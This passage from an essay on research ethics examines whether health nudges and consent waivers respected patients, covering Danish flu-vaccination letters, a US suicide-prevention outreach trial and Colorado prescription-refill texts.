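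Guilt is a smaller worry here than with booked vaccination appointments, because these patients generally already had a reason to see a specialist, and the text gives them a number to call if they no longer want to. A patient who stays away because she was unhappy with her previous care may still resent being told what her absence costs. The text that says missed appointments will be recorded puts more pressure on her, because she may wonder how the hospital will use the record. It also did no better than the £160 text, so the hospital has little reason to use it.

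### Nine letters to older Danes

Danish authorities, banks and hospitals write to people through an electronic mailbox called Digital Post. Everyone aged 15 or over must have one unless they obtain an exemption, for instance because of a disability or because they have no computer or smartphone (Lassen, Johansen and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*). People get an email and a text message when a letter arrives, and log in to read it.

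In September 2022, researchers used this system for NUDGE-FLU, a trial of 964,870 people aged 65 or over. They randomly assigned half of the households to usual care and the other half to one of nine letters about flu vaccination. The Hospitalist (2023), a publication for hospital doctors, printed the wording in English. One letter presented vaccination as a way to protect "yourself and your loved ones", while another warned that low vaccination could "place you and your loved ones at risk". Other letters reported that 78% of older Danes had got the vaccine the year before, quoted a health official's recommendation, encouraged people to write down their appointment time, or left out the recipient's name. Another added that the vaccine "also seems to protect against cardiovascular disease". One group received a standard letter once, and another received it twice.

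The letter about heart disease raised vaccination from 80.12% to 81.00%, and sending the standard letter twice raised it to 80.85%. None of the other seven approaches had a detectable effect. The University of Copenhagen's *Risk of heart problems makes Danes get flu vaccination* (2023) suggests a larger effect than these figures support, since the heart letter led to about one additional vaccination per 110 recipients.

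The warning about loved ones and its positive counterpart came closest to framing in the strict sense, and neither worked. The successful heart letter gave people a fact they may not have known. Tor Biering-Sørensen, the trial's chief investigator, credits "just telling people" about this benefit. The researchers chose that fact because they hoped it would persuade, but a patient can check it, ask her doctor about it and decide how much it matters to her. Giving her such a fact is therefore easier to reconcile with her own reasoning than a change of emphasis that works only if she does not notice it.

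The additional vaccinations did not detectably improve health. *Clinical Outcomes With Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination* (2024) reports that 1.0% of people in each group, heart-letter and usual-care, went to hospital with pneumonia or flu by the following May. Deaths and hospital admissions for any cause were also about equally common in the two groups.

A trial of this kind could hardly have found a benefit, however effective the vaccine was. The heart-letter group had 38,586 people in the analysis, so a rise of 0.88 percentage points means about 340 additional vaccinations. If those 340 people had the same risk as everyone else, only three or four of them would have been admitted to hospital with pneumonia or flu without the vaccine. Preventing all of those admissions would not have made a detectable difference in a group with 396 admissions. The result is therefore weak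 evidence about the vaccine, but it does show that the average recipient could gain very little from the letter.

The letters may also have unintentionally reduced Covid-19 vaccination. CIDRAP's *Electronic nudges to get flu shot may unwittingly lower COVID vaccination* reports that 86.16% of people who got any of the letters had a Covid-19 vaccination that season, compared with 86.52% of those who got usual care. Across all 345,493 recipients analysed, that is about 1,240 fewer vaccinations. The researchers caution that such a small difference may have been statistically significant mainly because the trial was so large. They found no difference in Covid-19 infections or hospital admissions. If the effect is real, letters about flu vaccination changed a decision they did not mention, and recipients could not have known to guard against that.

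### Why the effect was larger in younger patients

The following year, the effect of letters on younger people was about thirteen times as large. *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Patients With Chronic Diseases* (2024), by Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues, describes NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC, a trial with 299,881 Danes aged 18 to 64 who qualified for free flu vaccination because of a chronic disease. Of those who got one of six letters, 39.6% were vaccinated by New Year's Day, compared with 27.9% of those who got no letter.

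Letters raised vaccination more in the younger group partly because more of that group would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. In NUDGE-FLU, about 20% of older people went unvaccinated under usual care, and the heart letter changed the outcome for about 4% of that 20%. In NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC, about 72% of the younger group went unvaccinated without a letter. If letters had again changed the outcome for only 4% of these people, vaccination would have risen by about three percentage points instead of nearly twelve.

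The comparison groups explain much of the remaining difference between the trials' results. In NUDGE-FLU, the Danish Health Authority sent everyone, including the usual-care group, a vaccination letter within days of the trial letters, so the trial measured the effect of an additional letter. The health authority does not send its letter to people under 65, even those who qualify for the free vaccine, so the later trial compared a letter with no letter. Lassen and colleagues think many of these patients may not have known they qualified. The trial letters also included a link for booking an appointment, which saved some effort.

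Wording contributed little to this larger effect. The vaccination rate was 39.8% among patients sent the heart letter and 41.8% among those sent the letter twice. Since the six groups were about the same size, the other four must have averaged around 39.0%. One letter of almost any kind therefore added about 11 percentage points, and the heart message added less than one more. Patients sent the letter twice had a higher rate, but they received a second reminder with the same wording.

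Later trials cast doubt on even this small advantage for the heart message. NUDGE-FLU-2 included 881,373 Danes aged 65 or over in 2023 and tested letters that had worked before alongside new ones (Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues, *Rationale and design of NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC and NUDGE-FLU-2*). Together, the letters raised vaccination by 0.31 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and no single letter had a significant effect (Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues, *Electronic nudges for sustained influenza vaccination uptake in older adults*, 2024).

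An American trial, KP-VACCINATE, is a more direct test of the heart message. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, sent vaccination emails to about 3.7 million adults in autumn 2024. Some members got emails about the heart, while others got only routine reminders (Kaiser Permanente, *Email reminders that the flu vaccine protects the heart*, 2025). Bhatt, Berry and Parikh report slightly lower vaccination among those who got a heart message. Vaccination rates were low, which left plenty of room for improvement, but everyone received reminders, so only the wording differed.

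| Trial | Comparison | Vaccinated in comparison group | Vaccinated with tested messages | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE-FLU | Heart letter added to usual care, age 65 or over | 80.12% | 81.00% | Sanofi |
| NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC | Any trial letter or none, age 18–64 with chronic disease | 27.9% | 39.6% | None |
| NUDGE-FLU-2 | Any trial letter or usual care, age 65 or over | 76.02% | 76.32% | Not named in the abstract |
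| KP-VACCINATE | Heart emails or routine emails, US adults | 32.60% | 32.41% | Kaiser Permanente's Garfield Memorial Fund |

Sanofi makes vaccines, so it had a commercial interest in NUDGE-FLU. A patient opening a letter in a government mailbox would have little reason to suspect this, which is a reason to tell her. It is not a reason to dismiss the evidence that letters work, because the largest effect comes from a trial without outside funding. However, Biering-Sørensen, one of that trial's senior researchers, has received research grants and lecture fees from Sanofi and other drug companies.

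### A trial that "did not restrict" autonomy

Nobody asked the participants in NUDGE-FLU-CHRONIC for consent, and the people who got no letter did not know they were the control group in a trial. Lassen and colleagues report that the research ethics committee for Denmark's capital region required neither ethical approval nor informed consent, because the trial "did not restrict the autonomy of the participants".

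The ethics committee for the London trials also allowed the researchers to go without individual consent, but for different reasons. Asking would have burdened patients more than the texts did and undermined the results, and the risk of harm was low. An Australian committee accepted similar reasons for waiving consent in *Nudging towards COVID-19 and influenza vaccination uptake in medically at-risk children*. On this reasoning, patients have a claim to be asked, but researchers may sometimes go ahead without asking. The Danish reason implies that the patients had no such claim.

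If autonomy means having options, the Danish committee was right. The letters took no option away, and about 60% of recipients were still unvaccinated at the New Year. A patient who learned from the letter that she could get the vaccine free gained an option she could not have used before.

The same reasoning is less comforting for the 87,059 people who got no letter. If they had been sent one and responded as the others did, about 10,200 more of them would have been vaccinated. The trial did not make them worse off than before, since the authorities did not usually write to people their age and public campaigns could still reach them. But many may have missed a free vaccine because they did not know about it. *Nationwide Utilization of Danish Government Electronic Letter System*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes another trial that the research group ran the next season. It had 308,978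 participants and again included a group without a letter. The case for leaving people uninformed was weaker by then, because the new trial's stated purpose was to confirm an effect that the first had already demonstrated.

The letters less clearly left patients free from another's control. A letter is easy to ignore, so it meets Saghai's requirement that a patient can resist an influence with little effort. However, recipients could not decline official post simply because they did not want it, and nobody offered them a way to opt out of the trial. A named doctor at a regional hospital sent the letters through the government's system, and some recipients may have read the advice as an instruction.

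Schmidt and Engelen's idea of domination raises a further problem because it applies to the researchers' power as well as to the letters they sent. The researchers could identify people with chronic diseases from national registries, write to them in a compulsory mailbox and follow their hospital admissions and deaths. Someone should check how researchers use that power. Ethics committees normally do, but the committee in this case gave up its part by ruling that the trial needed no ethical approval. Data authorities approved the use of the records, but that does not settle whether the letters were fair or whether anyone should have been able to refuse.

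Like the count of bookings in Philadelphia, the registry data cannot show whether patients acted on their own values, but some patients may not have welcomed the advice. In the diabetes analysis by Lassen and colleagues, letters raised vaccination by 9.1 points among people with diabetes and by 12.3 points among the others. The researchers suggest that people with diabetes receive so much health advice that some tire of it, or even act against it because they feel their autonomy is threatened.

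That explanation is speculative, and much of the gap has a simpler cause, which is that more people with diabetes would have had the vaccine without a letter (36.5%, compared with 25.9% in the other group). If letters had persuaded the same share of the remaining people in both groups, the effect in people with diabetes would have been about 10.5 points, so resistance to advice would have to explain only about 1.4 points. The paper also reports a ruling that the trial did not restrict autonomy, then suggests that some participants may have felt the letters threatened it. Both can be true, because people can feel pressured without losing an option, but the ruling does not address whether participants felt pressured.

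If the Danish committee's reason is only that the letters left recipients' options open, it would also mean that no trial of a nudge ever needs consent, because nudges leave options open by definition. A letter falsely warning that the vaccine was about to run out would leave every option open, but it would plainly interfere with the recipient's ability to decide for herself. The London committee's reasons would not exempt a trial of that letter from consent, because a false warning could cause harm and would be more than a small change to a routine message. Those reasons would probably have justified the Danish trial too, since its letters were easy to ignore and asking everyone for consent first would have told the control group about the vaccine.

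### Framing and valid consent

A patient consents to the vaccine later, at the clinic, but she may do so because of beliefs the letter gave her. Whether the letter's framing can invalidate her consent is therefore a separate question from whether researchers needed permission to send it.

Cohen thinks nudging can improve informed consent. Doctors have a duty to respect a patient's choices and another to act for her good, and these conflict when she seems about to choose badly. A nudge might help her choose well while leaving the decision to her. Cohen concedes that nudging can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses but defends it in a wide range of other conditions.

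Much of the literature on nudging holds that a nudge should be easy to resist, transparent and compatible with rational decision-making. Kiener uses two cases described earlier, the trusted nurse and the ambush on live television, to show that these conditions do not settle whether consent is valid. The patient's consent is valid even though the nurse's influence meets none of them. The ambush meets all of them, since the man has enough experience of interviews to avoid answering, but Kiener still judges it illegitimate. Kiener therefore asks instead whether the nudger could justify the influence to the person.

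In a variation on the nurse case, the patient misunderstands the nurse, thinks he is telling her to have the operation, and agrees without considering the evidence. Kiener accepts that her consent may then be invalid, even though the nurse said nothing different, because validity depends on how the influence affects her reasoning. This matters especially for automated messages. A nurse at the bedside might notice the misunderstanding and correct it, but researchers who send the same letter to thousands of people cannot see how each of them understands it.

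Kiener also warns that drawing attention to evidence can undermine consent. A doctor can make some facts vivid and others easy to miss without saying anything false. The heart letter emphasises one possible benefit, but its sender could tell the patient, "You may care about your heart, and there is evidence that this vaccine helps protect it." This would be a reasonable justification if the evidence supports the claim and the clinic tells her about side effects before the injection. The hospital that sent the £160 text would have to explain why it presented an average price as the cost of a particular patient's absence.

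Cohen and Kiener could probably agree on the heart letter. A harder case is a surgeon who mentions only the 90% chance of success because she is sure that the operation is best for her patient. This frame works because people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so it may fall under Cohen's exception for exploiting cognitive weaknesses, even though Cohen's hope of reconciling the doctor's two duties might seem to favour her. She would also struggle to justify the frame to the patient, since she could easily have mentioned the 10% chance of failure. Giving both figures would let her recommend the operation without relying on the frame.

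An experiment from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that people's moral judgement of a nudge in healthcare depends strongly on the point of view from which they consider it, and that doctors and patients differ significantly. Some defenders of nudging by doctors point out that most of the public supports it. The experiment weakens this argument, because support for nudging in general does not show that patients would accept a particular nudge aimed at them. The researchers also worry that doctors may underestimate how much nudges can damage informed consent and patients' trust.

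This is a practical difficulty for Kiener's test. A doctor or hospital manager who asks "Could I justify this to my patients?" is likely to answer from the provider's point of view, and may sincerely get it wrong. The experiment concerned doctors' nudges in clinical care, so the gap may be smaller for routine reminders, or larger because the people who write automated messages seldom meet the patients who read them.

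Telling patients about a nudge would at least give them a chance to object and, as with disclosed defaults, the nudge can still work. In *Impact of a Transparent Easy Nudge-Based Notification on the Follow-Up Examination Behaviors*, a Japanese study of 69 workers with abnormal health-check results, one group learned in advance that their notification would use a nudge and why. In this group, 48.6% attended a follow-up examination, compared with 20.6% of workers whose notification had no nudge. The study shows that a disclosed nudge can work, but it was small and had no group with an undisclosed nudge, so it cannot show whether disclosure weakened the effect.

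Providers can also show patients the wording before sending it. Barts Health could have asked a few dozen outpatients what they understood by "costs NHS £160" and whether they still thought the text was fair after hearing how the researchers had calculated the figure. This would take an afternoon in a waiting room, and it would test the hospital's justification for the text on the patients who are owed one.

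## Online suicide-prevention outreach to patients who had not been asked

The London researchers could do without individual consent partly because a reworded reminder carries little risk. Ethics boards in the United States accepted a similar argument for online outreach to people who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. Researchers in that trial randomised 18,882 patients before asking any of them. Patients offered one of the two programmes later harmed themselves more often than patients who were not contacted.

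### Randomising first and asking afterwards

The four health systems in the trial provide both care and insurance. They routinely give patients a depression questionnaire, which includes a question about how often they have had thoughts of death or self-harm. In *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) expected about 4% of patients who answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" to attempt suicide within 18 months.

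Each week, software searched the records for adults who had given either answer. It kept only those who had used the system's online messaging in the past year, and excluded people with dementia, people who needed an interpreter and anyone who had asked not to receive research invitations. It immediately assigned each remaining patient at random to one of three groups.

Patients in one group got an online message offering care management. A care manager would regularly ask about their suicidal thoughts, recommend how soon they should see a clinician and keep that clinician informed. Another group was offered a short online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured psychotherapy that reduces repeated self-harm. The course taught mindfulness, mindful attention to a current emotion, acting against an urge, and paced breathing, and a coach sent encouragement and reminders.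 Clinicians wrote to patients in both programmes, so the outreach was only partly automated.

The invitation described the programme as part of a research study, listed possible risks and stated that the patient could refuse. Nobody contacted her again if she declined, but if she ignored the invitation, she got a reminder and up to two more rounds of invitations over the next eight weeks. The third group continued with usual care and heard nothing about the study.

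In 1979, the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed that researchers randomise patients first and seek consent afterwards. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar explain in *Zelen design clinical trials* (2021) that he hoped to make trials easier to join, because doctors dislike admitting uncertainty and patients dislike the chance of missing a new treatment. In the "single consent" version, researchers ask only the patients assigned to the new treatment. In the "double consent" version, they ask everyone, but tell each patient only about her assigned treatment. In both versions, they compare the groups as originally assigned, including patients who refuse. The suicide-prevention trial used a modified single-consent design, with a shortened consent message.

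Zelen regarded refusals as a drawback of the design, but Simon and colleagues wanted the result to include patients who refused. A health system that adopts outreach has to send it to everyone at risk, including people who would never volunteer for a trial. A caring message might help a patient who never takes up the programme, or offend another so much that she makes less use of the care she needs. A trial limited to people who had agreed to outreach would miss both effects. Telling the control group about programmes they could not have might also disappoint them and distort the comparison.

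### Uptake and self-harm

The main results appeared in JAMA as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) gives a fuller breakdown of who took part.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills course |
|---|---|---|---|
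| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Declined the invitation | Not invited | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Never replied | Not invited | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| Took part at all | Not invited | 30.9% | 38.8% |
| Took part beyond three months | Not invited | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Took part beyond nine months | Not invited | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Self-harm within 18 months | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% interval) | 1 | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

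The self-harm figures include 45 deaths across the three groups. The 3.1% for usual care comes from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The JAMA abstract gives 3.27%, which does not match the counts it reports. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events accumulate in two groups, so 1.29 means self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate among patients offered the course, or about eight more patients per 1,000.

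Simon and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction in risk, because health-system leaders thought a smaller benefit would not justify adopting a programme. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit that large for either programme. The evidence that the course caused harm is weaker, since the lower end of its interval is barely above 1. The hazard ratio was 1.34 for self-harm that led to hospital admission or death, and 1.17 for a broader definition that included unconfirmed cases. Both ratios were above 1, but neither result was statistically significant.

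The investigators suggest that some patients found the programmes too limited and became more discouraged, according to *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, a Mental Elf commentary on the trial. In both programmes, patients who started and stopped within three months had the highest risk, and those who declined had the lowest. About two-thirds of those who started the skills course stopped that early, compared with about a sixth in care management. But some patients may have stopped because they were already getting worse. Randomisation cannot rule this out, because nobody can identify the patients in usual care who would have started and stopped.

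Simon and Shortreed also considered whether contact with the programme made patients more likely to seek care after self-harm, or clinicians more likely to record it. Patients have less choice about seeking care when an injury is severe, so the difference should be smaller for severe events if this were the explanation. The estimate for severe events was no smaller, though it was less precise.

The course was also a much reduced form of DBT, with fewer skills and no group sessions. Earlier trials had tested intensive treatment on a few hundred motivated volunteers, while this one offered a brief version to thousands of people who had not asked for it. Simon and Shortreed ask, "Did we skip a step?" Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a team cannot know how a patient is reacting to its messages without real-time feedback, and that it should stop contacting anyone who finds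 them unhelpful.

None of this is evidence against full DBT or against asking patients about suicidal thoughts. The investigators stress the second point in a passage quoted by Psychiatric News (2022). SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that every patient in the trial had access to specialist mental health care, so the comparison might come out differently among people without it.

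### The conditions for a waiver, before and after the results

The investigators needed a waiver of consent to randomise patients without asking them. The Common Rule, the federal rules on research, set four relevant conditions: the study must pose no more than minimal risk, it must be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must give participants further information afterwards where appropriate. Simon went through these conditions with federal officials in May 2013. The minutes, *Ethics/Regulatory Call with Dr. Simons' Demonstration Project* (2013), record no concerns about the waivers or the judgement that the study posed minimal risk.

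Review boards later questioned how a trial could be minimal risk when its participants were at risk of suicide. The investigators answered that only the risk added by the study counts, and that assignment to usual care added none because those patients got the treatment they would have got anyway. The other patients were only offered a programme based on treatments that work, and they could refuse it.

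The last part of that argument was open to doubt from the start. The evidence for DBT came from people who had agreed to intensive therapy, and it did not establish that a brief course was safe for people who had not sought one. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019), in *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials*, argue that looking for unknown harms is less valuable when researchers have already studied the treatments or their components well. The components of the skills course were well studied, but the way the trial delivered them was new. The trial's researchers did acknowledge in the protocol that either programme might harm some patients, and they planned to check for harm three times a year.

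The rule concerns the harm that the boards could anticipate, so the result does not prove that they judged badly. But a board could hardly call the same course minimal risk today. A committee advising HHS, the US health department, recommended in 2008 that the threshold reflect the ordinary risks of an average person's life. On that reading, the danger people already face does not permit researchers to expose them to more additional risk. Eight more patients per 1,000 harming themselves is well above any such threshold.

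The trial has a stronger claim to have met the impracticability condition. According to the committee's letter, the research must be impracticable with consent, and it is not enough that consent would be slow or expensive to obtain. A trial of volunteers could not have answered the health systems' question, and the uptake figures support this, since about 44% of patients in each programme group never replied to an invitation. *The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes a compromise in which everyone first agrees to be followed and only the treatment group gets a second request. Because so many patients did not reply, that design would probably have excluded much of the population the investigators wanted to study. Notifying everyone and letting them opt out, as researchers did for medication refill texts in Colorado, would have meant contacting the control group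 about suicidal thoughts, which is itself a kind of outreach.

The investigators addressed the condition on rights and welfare by pointing out that patients could use any other care and that refusing would not affect their insurance. The harm that emerged does not automatically breach this condition, which concerns the effect of the waiver rather than of the course. Patients who took the course had accepted an offer that described it as research and promised no benefit. But they agreed without a full account of the experiment, because they did not know about the other programme or the usual-care group. The waiver also exposed people to repeated invitations that they might have declined in advance, and the trial cannot show whether the invitations caused any of the harm.

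When a patient declined a programme, the researchers still followed her records and counted her outcome with her original group. One review board tried to give refusals more weight by ruling that the interim safety checks could not use refusers' outcomes. This made the checks less reliable, because patients who decline tend to be at lower risk, and removing them makes a programme look more dangerous than it is. The last check showed a possible increase in self-harm. The team then added the refusers, as the review board allowed in that event, and the difference fell below the alarm threshold. The independent safety board recommended continuing.

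Simon and Shortreed now think the checks should include everyone. That would protect patients better, but it would also use the records of people who said no the only time they were asked. An invitation that presented joining the programme and allowing the use of records as separate choices would at least tell patients that declining the programme does not end the use of their records.

The investigators decided not to tell the usual-care group about the study, even after it ended. They argued that telling those patients would give them no extra protection and might breach their confidentiality. This is still plausible for people whose care never changed. The results give more reason to inform patients who were offered the skills course, particularly any who blamed themselves for not benefiting from it. An impersonal message about self-harm could distress them, so it would be better for their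 own clinician to tell them.

### Outreach with no trial and no consent

Simon says in *SPOT*, a presentation on the trial's origins, that health systems had made suicide prevention their top priority for quality improvement before the trial began. A provider can adopt outreach as part of that work without a control group and without asking patients whether they want it. The Mental Elf notes that overstretched services can sometimes offer only a low-intensity version of DBT.

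If a health system had sent the skills course to every patient at risk, about 3.9% of them would have harmed themselves within 18 months. The trial's planners had assumed a rate of 3.8% for patients who received no programme, so the system would have had no reason to suspect the course. The difference was visible only in the comparison with patients who were offered no programme.

Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, describe a long-standing complaint that researchers must meet consent requirements that do not apply to clinicians who adopt an untested practice. They suggest that a study of a practice may warrant a waiver if patients are not asked to consent to that practice in ordinary care. This argument is persuasive for outreach that a provider would have introduced anyway, but less so for a course that investigators developed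 for their own trial, since patients might never have received it without the trial. The comparison with routine care could also support the opposite reform, requiring providers to test outreach to vulnerable patients before adopting it.

Gaining knowledge this way still limits patients' autonomy, because they could not decline to be studied. The Danish ethics committee avoided this issue by ruling that the vaccination trial did not restrict autonomy at all. Simon and colleagues instead concede that randomising people without telling them infringes the principle of treating them as autonomous agents. They ask boards to decide whether the scientific and public health benefits outweigh that infringement, even when a study meets every regulatory condition. This defence is more candid, but it leaves the decision to investigators and boards and gives the affected patients no say.

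### Consulting people like the patients

Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, propose giving an indirect say to patients who are not asked for consent. Before seeking a waiver of consent, investigators would by default explain the study to representatives of the people they plan to enrol, justify the waiver and ask for criticism while they can still change the design. The more a study affects patients' care, the stronger the case for consultation. In surveys, most people prefer to be asked before research begins, though many accept a waiver once they understand why the study needs one.

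Consulting patients beforehand can also reveal problems that would otherwise emerge when patients refuse. In a trial of longer dialysis sessions, which had a waiver, patients resisted having longer treatment than others at the same clinic, and the researchers had to stop the trial early. They later thought that consulting more patients beforehand might have led to a better design. In a stroke trial, former patients rewrote the notice about the study because they worried it would make people receiving usual care think their treatment was inferior.

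The suicide-prevention investigators considered a formal "community consent" procedure but rejected it, arguing that it would obscure the fact that they were randomising people without consent and would give those people no real protection. Largent and colleagues partly agree, since they do not regard consultation as consent by proxy. But they argue that discussing the waiver openly is more respectful than deciding on it in private, and may improve the study.

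The investigators worked closely with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts and attempts. These advisers joined surveys and focus groups, helped shape the messages and appeared in the course videos. They also helped choose three rounds of invitations, a compromise between those who found repeated contact intrusive and those who thought it too little for people in danger. As the protocol describes it, their advice concerned how to conduct the outreach rather than whether to randomise people without asking them.

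Their involvement did not prevent the apparent harm, so consultation cannot replace a control group or safety checks. A panel might still have asked what would happen to someone who tried the course and found it useless. Millie Witcher, a trainee clinical psychologist who has experienced self-harm, raises a related worry in The Mental Elf's commentary that services look for the quickest and cheapest way to stop people self-harming and leave little room to consider why they do it.

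Some of the 14 sets of guidelines that Siriwardana and colleagues reviewed include community involvement among their criteria for a waiver of consent. Largent and colleagues recommend community involvement as a default but oppose making it a regulatory requirement, because they fear it would become a formality. They also would not give community members a veto. If a panel of people with suicidal thoughts objected to being randomised without being asked, the investigators would have to weigh the objection but could still go ahead.

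## Medication refill texts in Colorado, with a chance to opt out

Researchers in Colorado also obtained a waiver of consent for the Nudge trial, which tested texts reminding patients to refill heart and diabetes prescriptions. Unlike the suicide-prevention researchers, who never told the usual-care group about their trial, they wrote to every patient first and offered a way to refuse. Ho, Glorioso and colleagues published the results in JAMA in December 2024 as *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*. The researchers also recorded who refused, when and how, which provides unusually detailed evidence about opt-out consent.

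### From the letter to the text

Three health systems took part: Denver Health, which serves many of the city's poorer patients, the University of Colorado's hospital (part of UCHealth), and the Veterans Affairs (VA) system in eastern Colorado. Software searched their records for adults recently prescribed medication for high blood pressure, diabetes or one of three other conditions. The researchers mailed 13,444 of these patients an information sheet, a refusal form and a stamped envelope. Patients who wanted to join "do not need to complete any forms", according to Denver Health's *Personalized patient data and behavioral nudges to improve adherence* (2020). Those who did not want to join had four weeks to return the refusal form, and 1,396 (10.4%) did.

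The post office returned another 415 packets. The researchers planned to phone these patients up to twice to check their addresses. They left out anyone they could not reach, so a returned packet did not count as agreement.

The software then checked pharmacy records every day. When a patient was a week late refilling a prescription, it randomly assigned her to one of four groups. The trial enrolled 9,501 patients this way, while another 2,132 never fell that far behind. One group got usual care and no texts. Another got plain reminders such as "You are due for a refill on your meds". The third got texts with behavioural wording, and the fourth got those texts plus a chatbot. *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021) describes a schedule of up to five messages in ten days. The messages stopped when a patient refilled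 the prescription or replied DONE, and began again the next time she was late. About 9% of patients had no mobile phone and got automated calls instead.

The behavioural texts used commitments, social norms and short stories. *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (Ho and Bull, 2023) includes one that began "We noticed you haven't refilled your" medication. It asked the patient to reply 1 if she would refill it within two days, or 2 if she was "still working on a plan". Both answers assume that she intends to refill. An earlier draft asked for the reason and offered "I don't like taking them" as one answer. The researchers interviewed 35 patients about the messages and found that they preferred direct, simple wording, but the simpler version has no answer for someone who has decided to stop taking the drug. She would have to write her own reply, which staff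 would read, or text STOP.

The chatbot followed a script, asking whether the problem was transport, cost or time, for example, and suggesting remedies. According to the trial's protocol, *Personalized patient data and behavioral nudges to improve adherence* (Allen, Bull and Plomondon, 2024), it was to keep offering a patient further options until she agreed to one. She could still ignore it, but a clinician who questioned a patient this way would seem pushy.

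### A few more days of medication

The trial's main measure was the proportion of days covered, the share of days on which a patient had a supply of her medication according to pharmacy records. This measure doesn't show whether she took the medication.

| Group | Patients analysed | Days covered, first 3 months | Days covered, 12 months | Median time to first refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2,321 | 56.2% | 60.6% | 15 days |
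| Plain reminder | 2,324 | 61.4% | 62.0% | 9 days |
| Behavioural text | 2,305 | 61.1% | 62.3% | 9 days |
| Behavioural text and chatbot | 2,319 | 61.6% | 63.0% | 10 days |

In the first three months, each kind of message raised coverage by about five percentage points. Over the whole year, after adjustment for differences between patients, the gains were only 2.0 to 2.3 points. Because the researchers compared three groups with usual care, they used a significance threshold of about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05 to limit the risk of a chance finding. The three p-values were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so none of the differences was statistically significant. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths were similar across the groups.

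Patients seem to have kept the extra days of medication they gained early and added a few more, though Ho and colleagues suggest that the effect faded, as the effects of other interventions often do. A gain of five percentage points over three months is four or five extra days, and two points over a year is seven or eight. The yearly percentage is lower because it averages the extra days over a longer period. One would expect this pattern from a message that gets late patients to the pharmacy sooner without changing why they were late. When patients fell behind again, the median gap was 15 to 17 days in the groups that got messages, compared with 20 days under usual care.

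The three-month result is weaker evidence than the one-year result because the researchers only decided to look at it afterwards. In their 2023 presentation, Ho and Bull listed better refill adherence among the trial's lessons. The JAMA paper gives priority to the planned one-year measure and concludes that the texts did not improve it.

The behavioural wording and the chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that of the plain reminder. Similarly, with the Danish flu letters, getting a letter mattered much more than what it said. A provider can therefore get the early gain without asking patients for promises or questioning them about their reasons.

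A later analysis, *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), seems more encouraging at first sight. It looked only at the 6,948 patients in the three message groups. The 47% who replied at least once had medication on 71% of days, compared with 55.9% for those who never replied. After adjustment, the difference was 15.2 percentage points.

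Despite the paper's title, this doesn't show that engagement improves adherence, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot determine cause. A patient who has just collected her pills has a reason to text DONE, so the refill may have caused the reply. People who answer messages may also be more organised about prescriptions. Even patients who texted STOP had coverage 9.6 points higher than those who never replied, although opting out is unlikely to have improved their refilling. If replying had raised coverage by 15 points for nearly half of the patients, and the messages had not harmed the rest, the message groups would have finished about seven points ahead of usual care, rather than the actual two or so.

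The analysis is better evidence about whom a trial would miss if it enrolled only people who respond. The researchers chose an opt-out design partly because they worried that asking for consent might bring in patients who already refill on time. Patients who never replied had much lower coverage, which suggests that this worry was justified.

### What silence covered

About nine in ten patients did not return the opt-out form and so were included in the pool for the trial. As with the unanswered flu-shot letters in New Jersey, the researchers could not tell which patients were content to be included and which had never opened the envelope. Many may have stayed in only because that was the default, but the trial had no opt-in group that would show how many.

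The letter does not seem to have informed everyone who received it. When patients texted back with questions, one of the two most common requests was for more information about the study. In a survey after the trial, 28% of respondents said they had found the messages confusing and 27% had privacy concerns, although only 100 of the 1,526 patients surveyed replied. The delay between the letter and the texts may also have been a problem, because patients entered the trial only when they were late with a refill, which could happen long after the four weeks for returning the form had passed.

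The trial's documents also describe her silence in different ways. The JAMA paper reports a waiver of consent, while the protocol describes an "opt-out consent process". The information sheet says the consent is meant both to inform patients and "to obtain permission to continue data collection". If the ethics board had waived consent, the trial did not depend on that permission, though a patient reading the sheet could reasonably think it did.

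The sheet left out some of what patients accepted by not opting out. It describes texts that a patient "may" receive, but does not mention random assignment or a group that would get no texts. It also omits the researchers' plan to tell clinicians regularly about their patients' missed refills, by weekly email unless a clinician preferred something else. In April 2020, with the ethics board's approval, the researchers began sending enrolled patients messages about Covid-19. They later proposed comparing Covid testing in those patients with testing in the usual-care group. A patient who had ignored a letter about prescriptions the previous winter could not have meant to agree to the Covid messages, the testing comparison, or the parts of the original study that the sheet left out.

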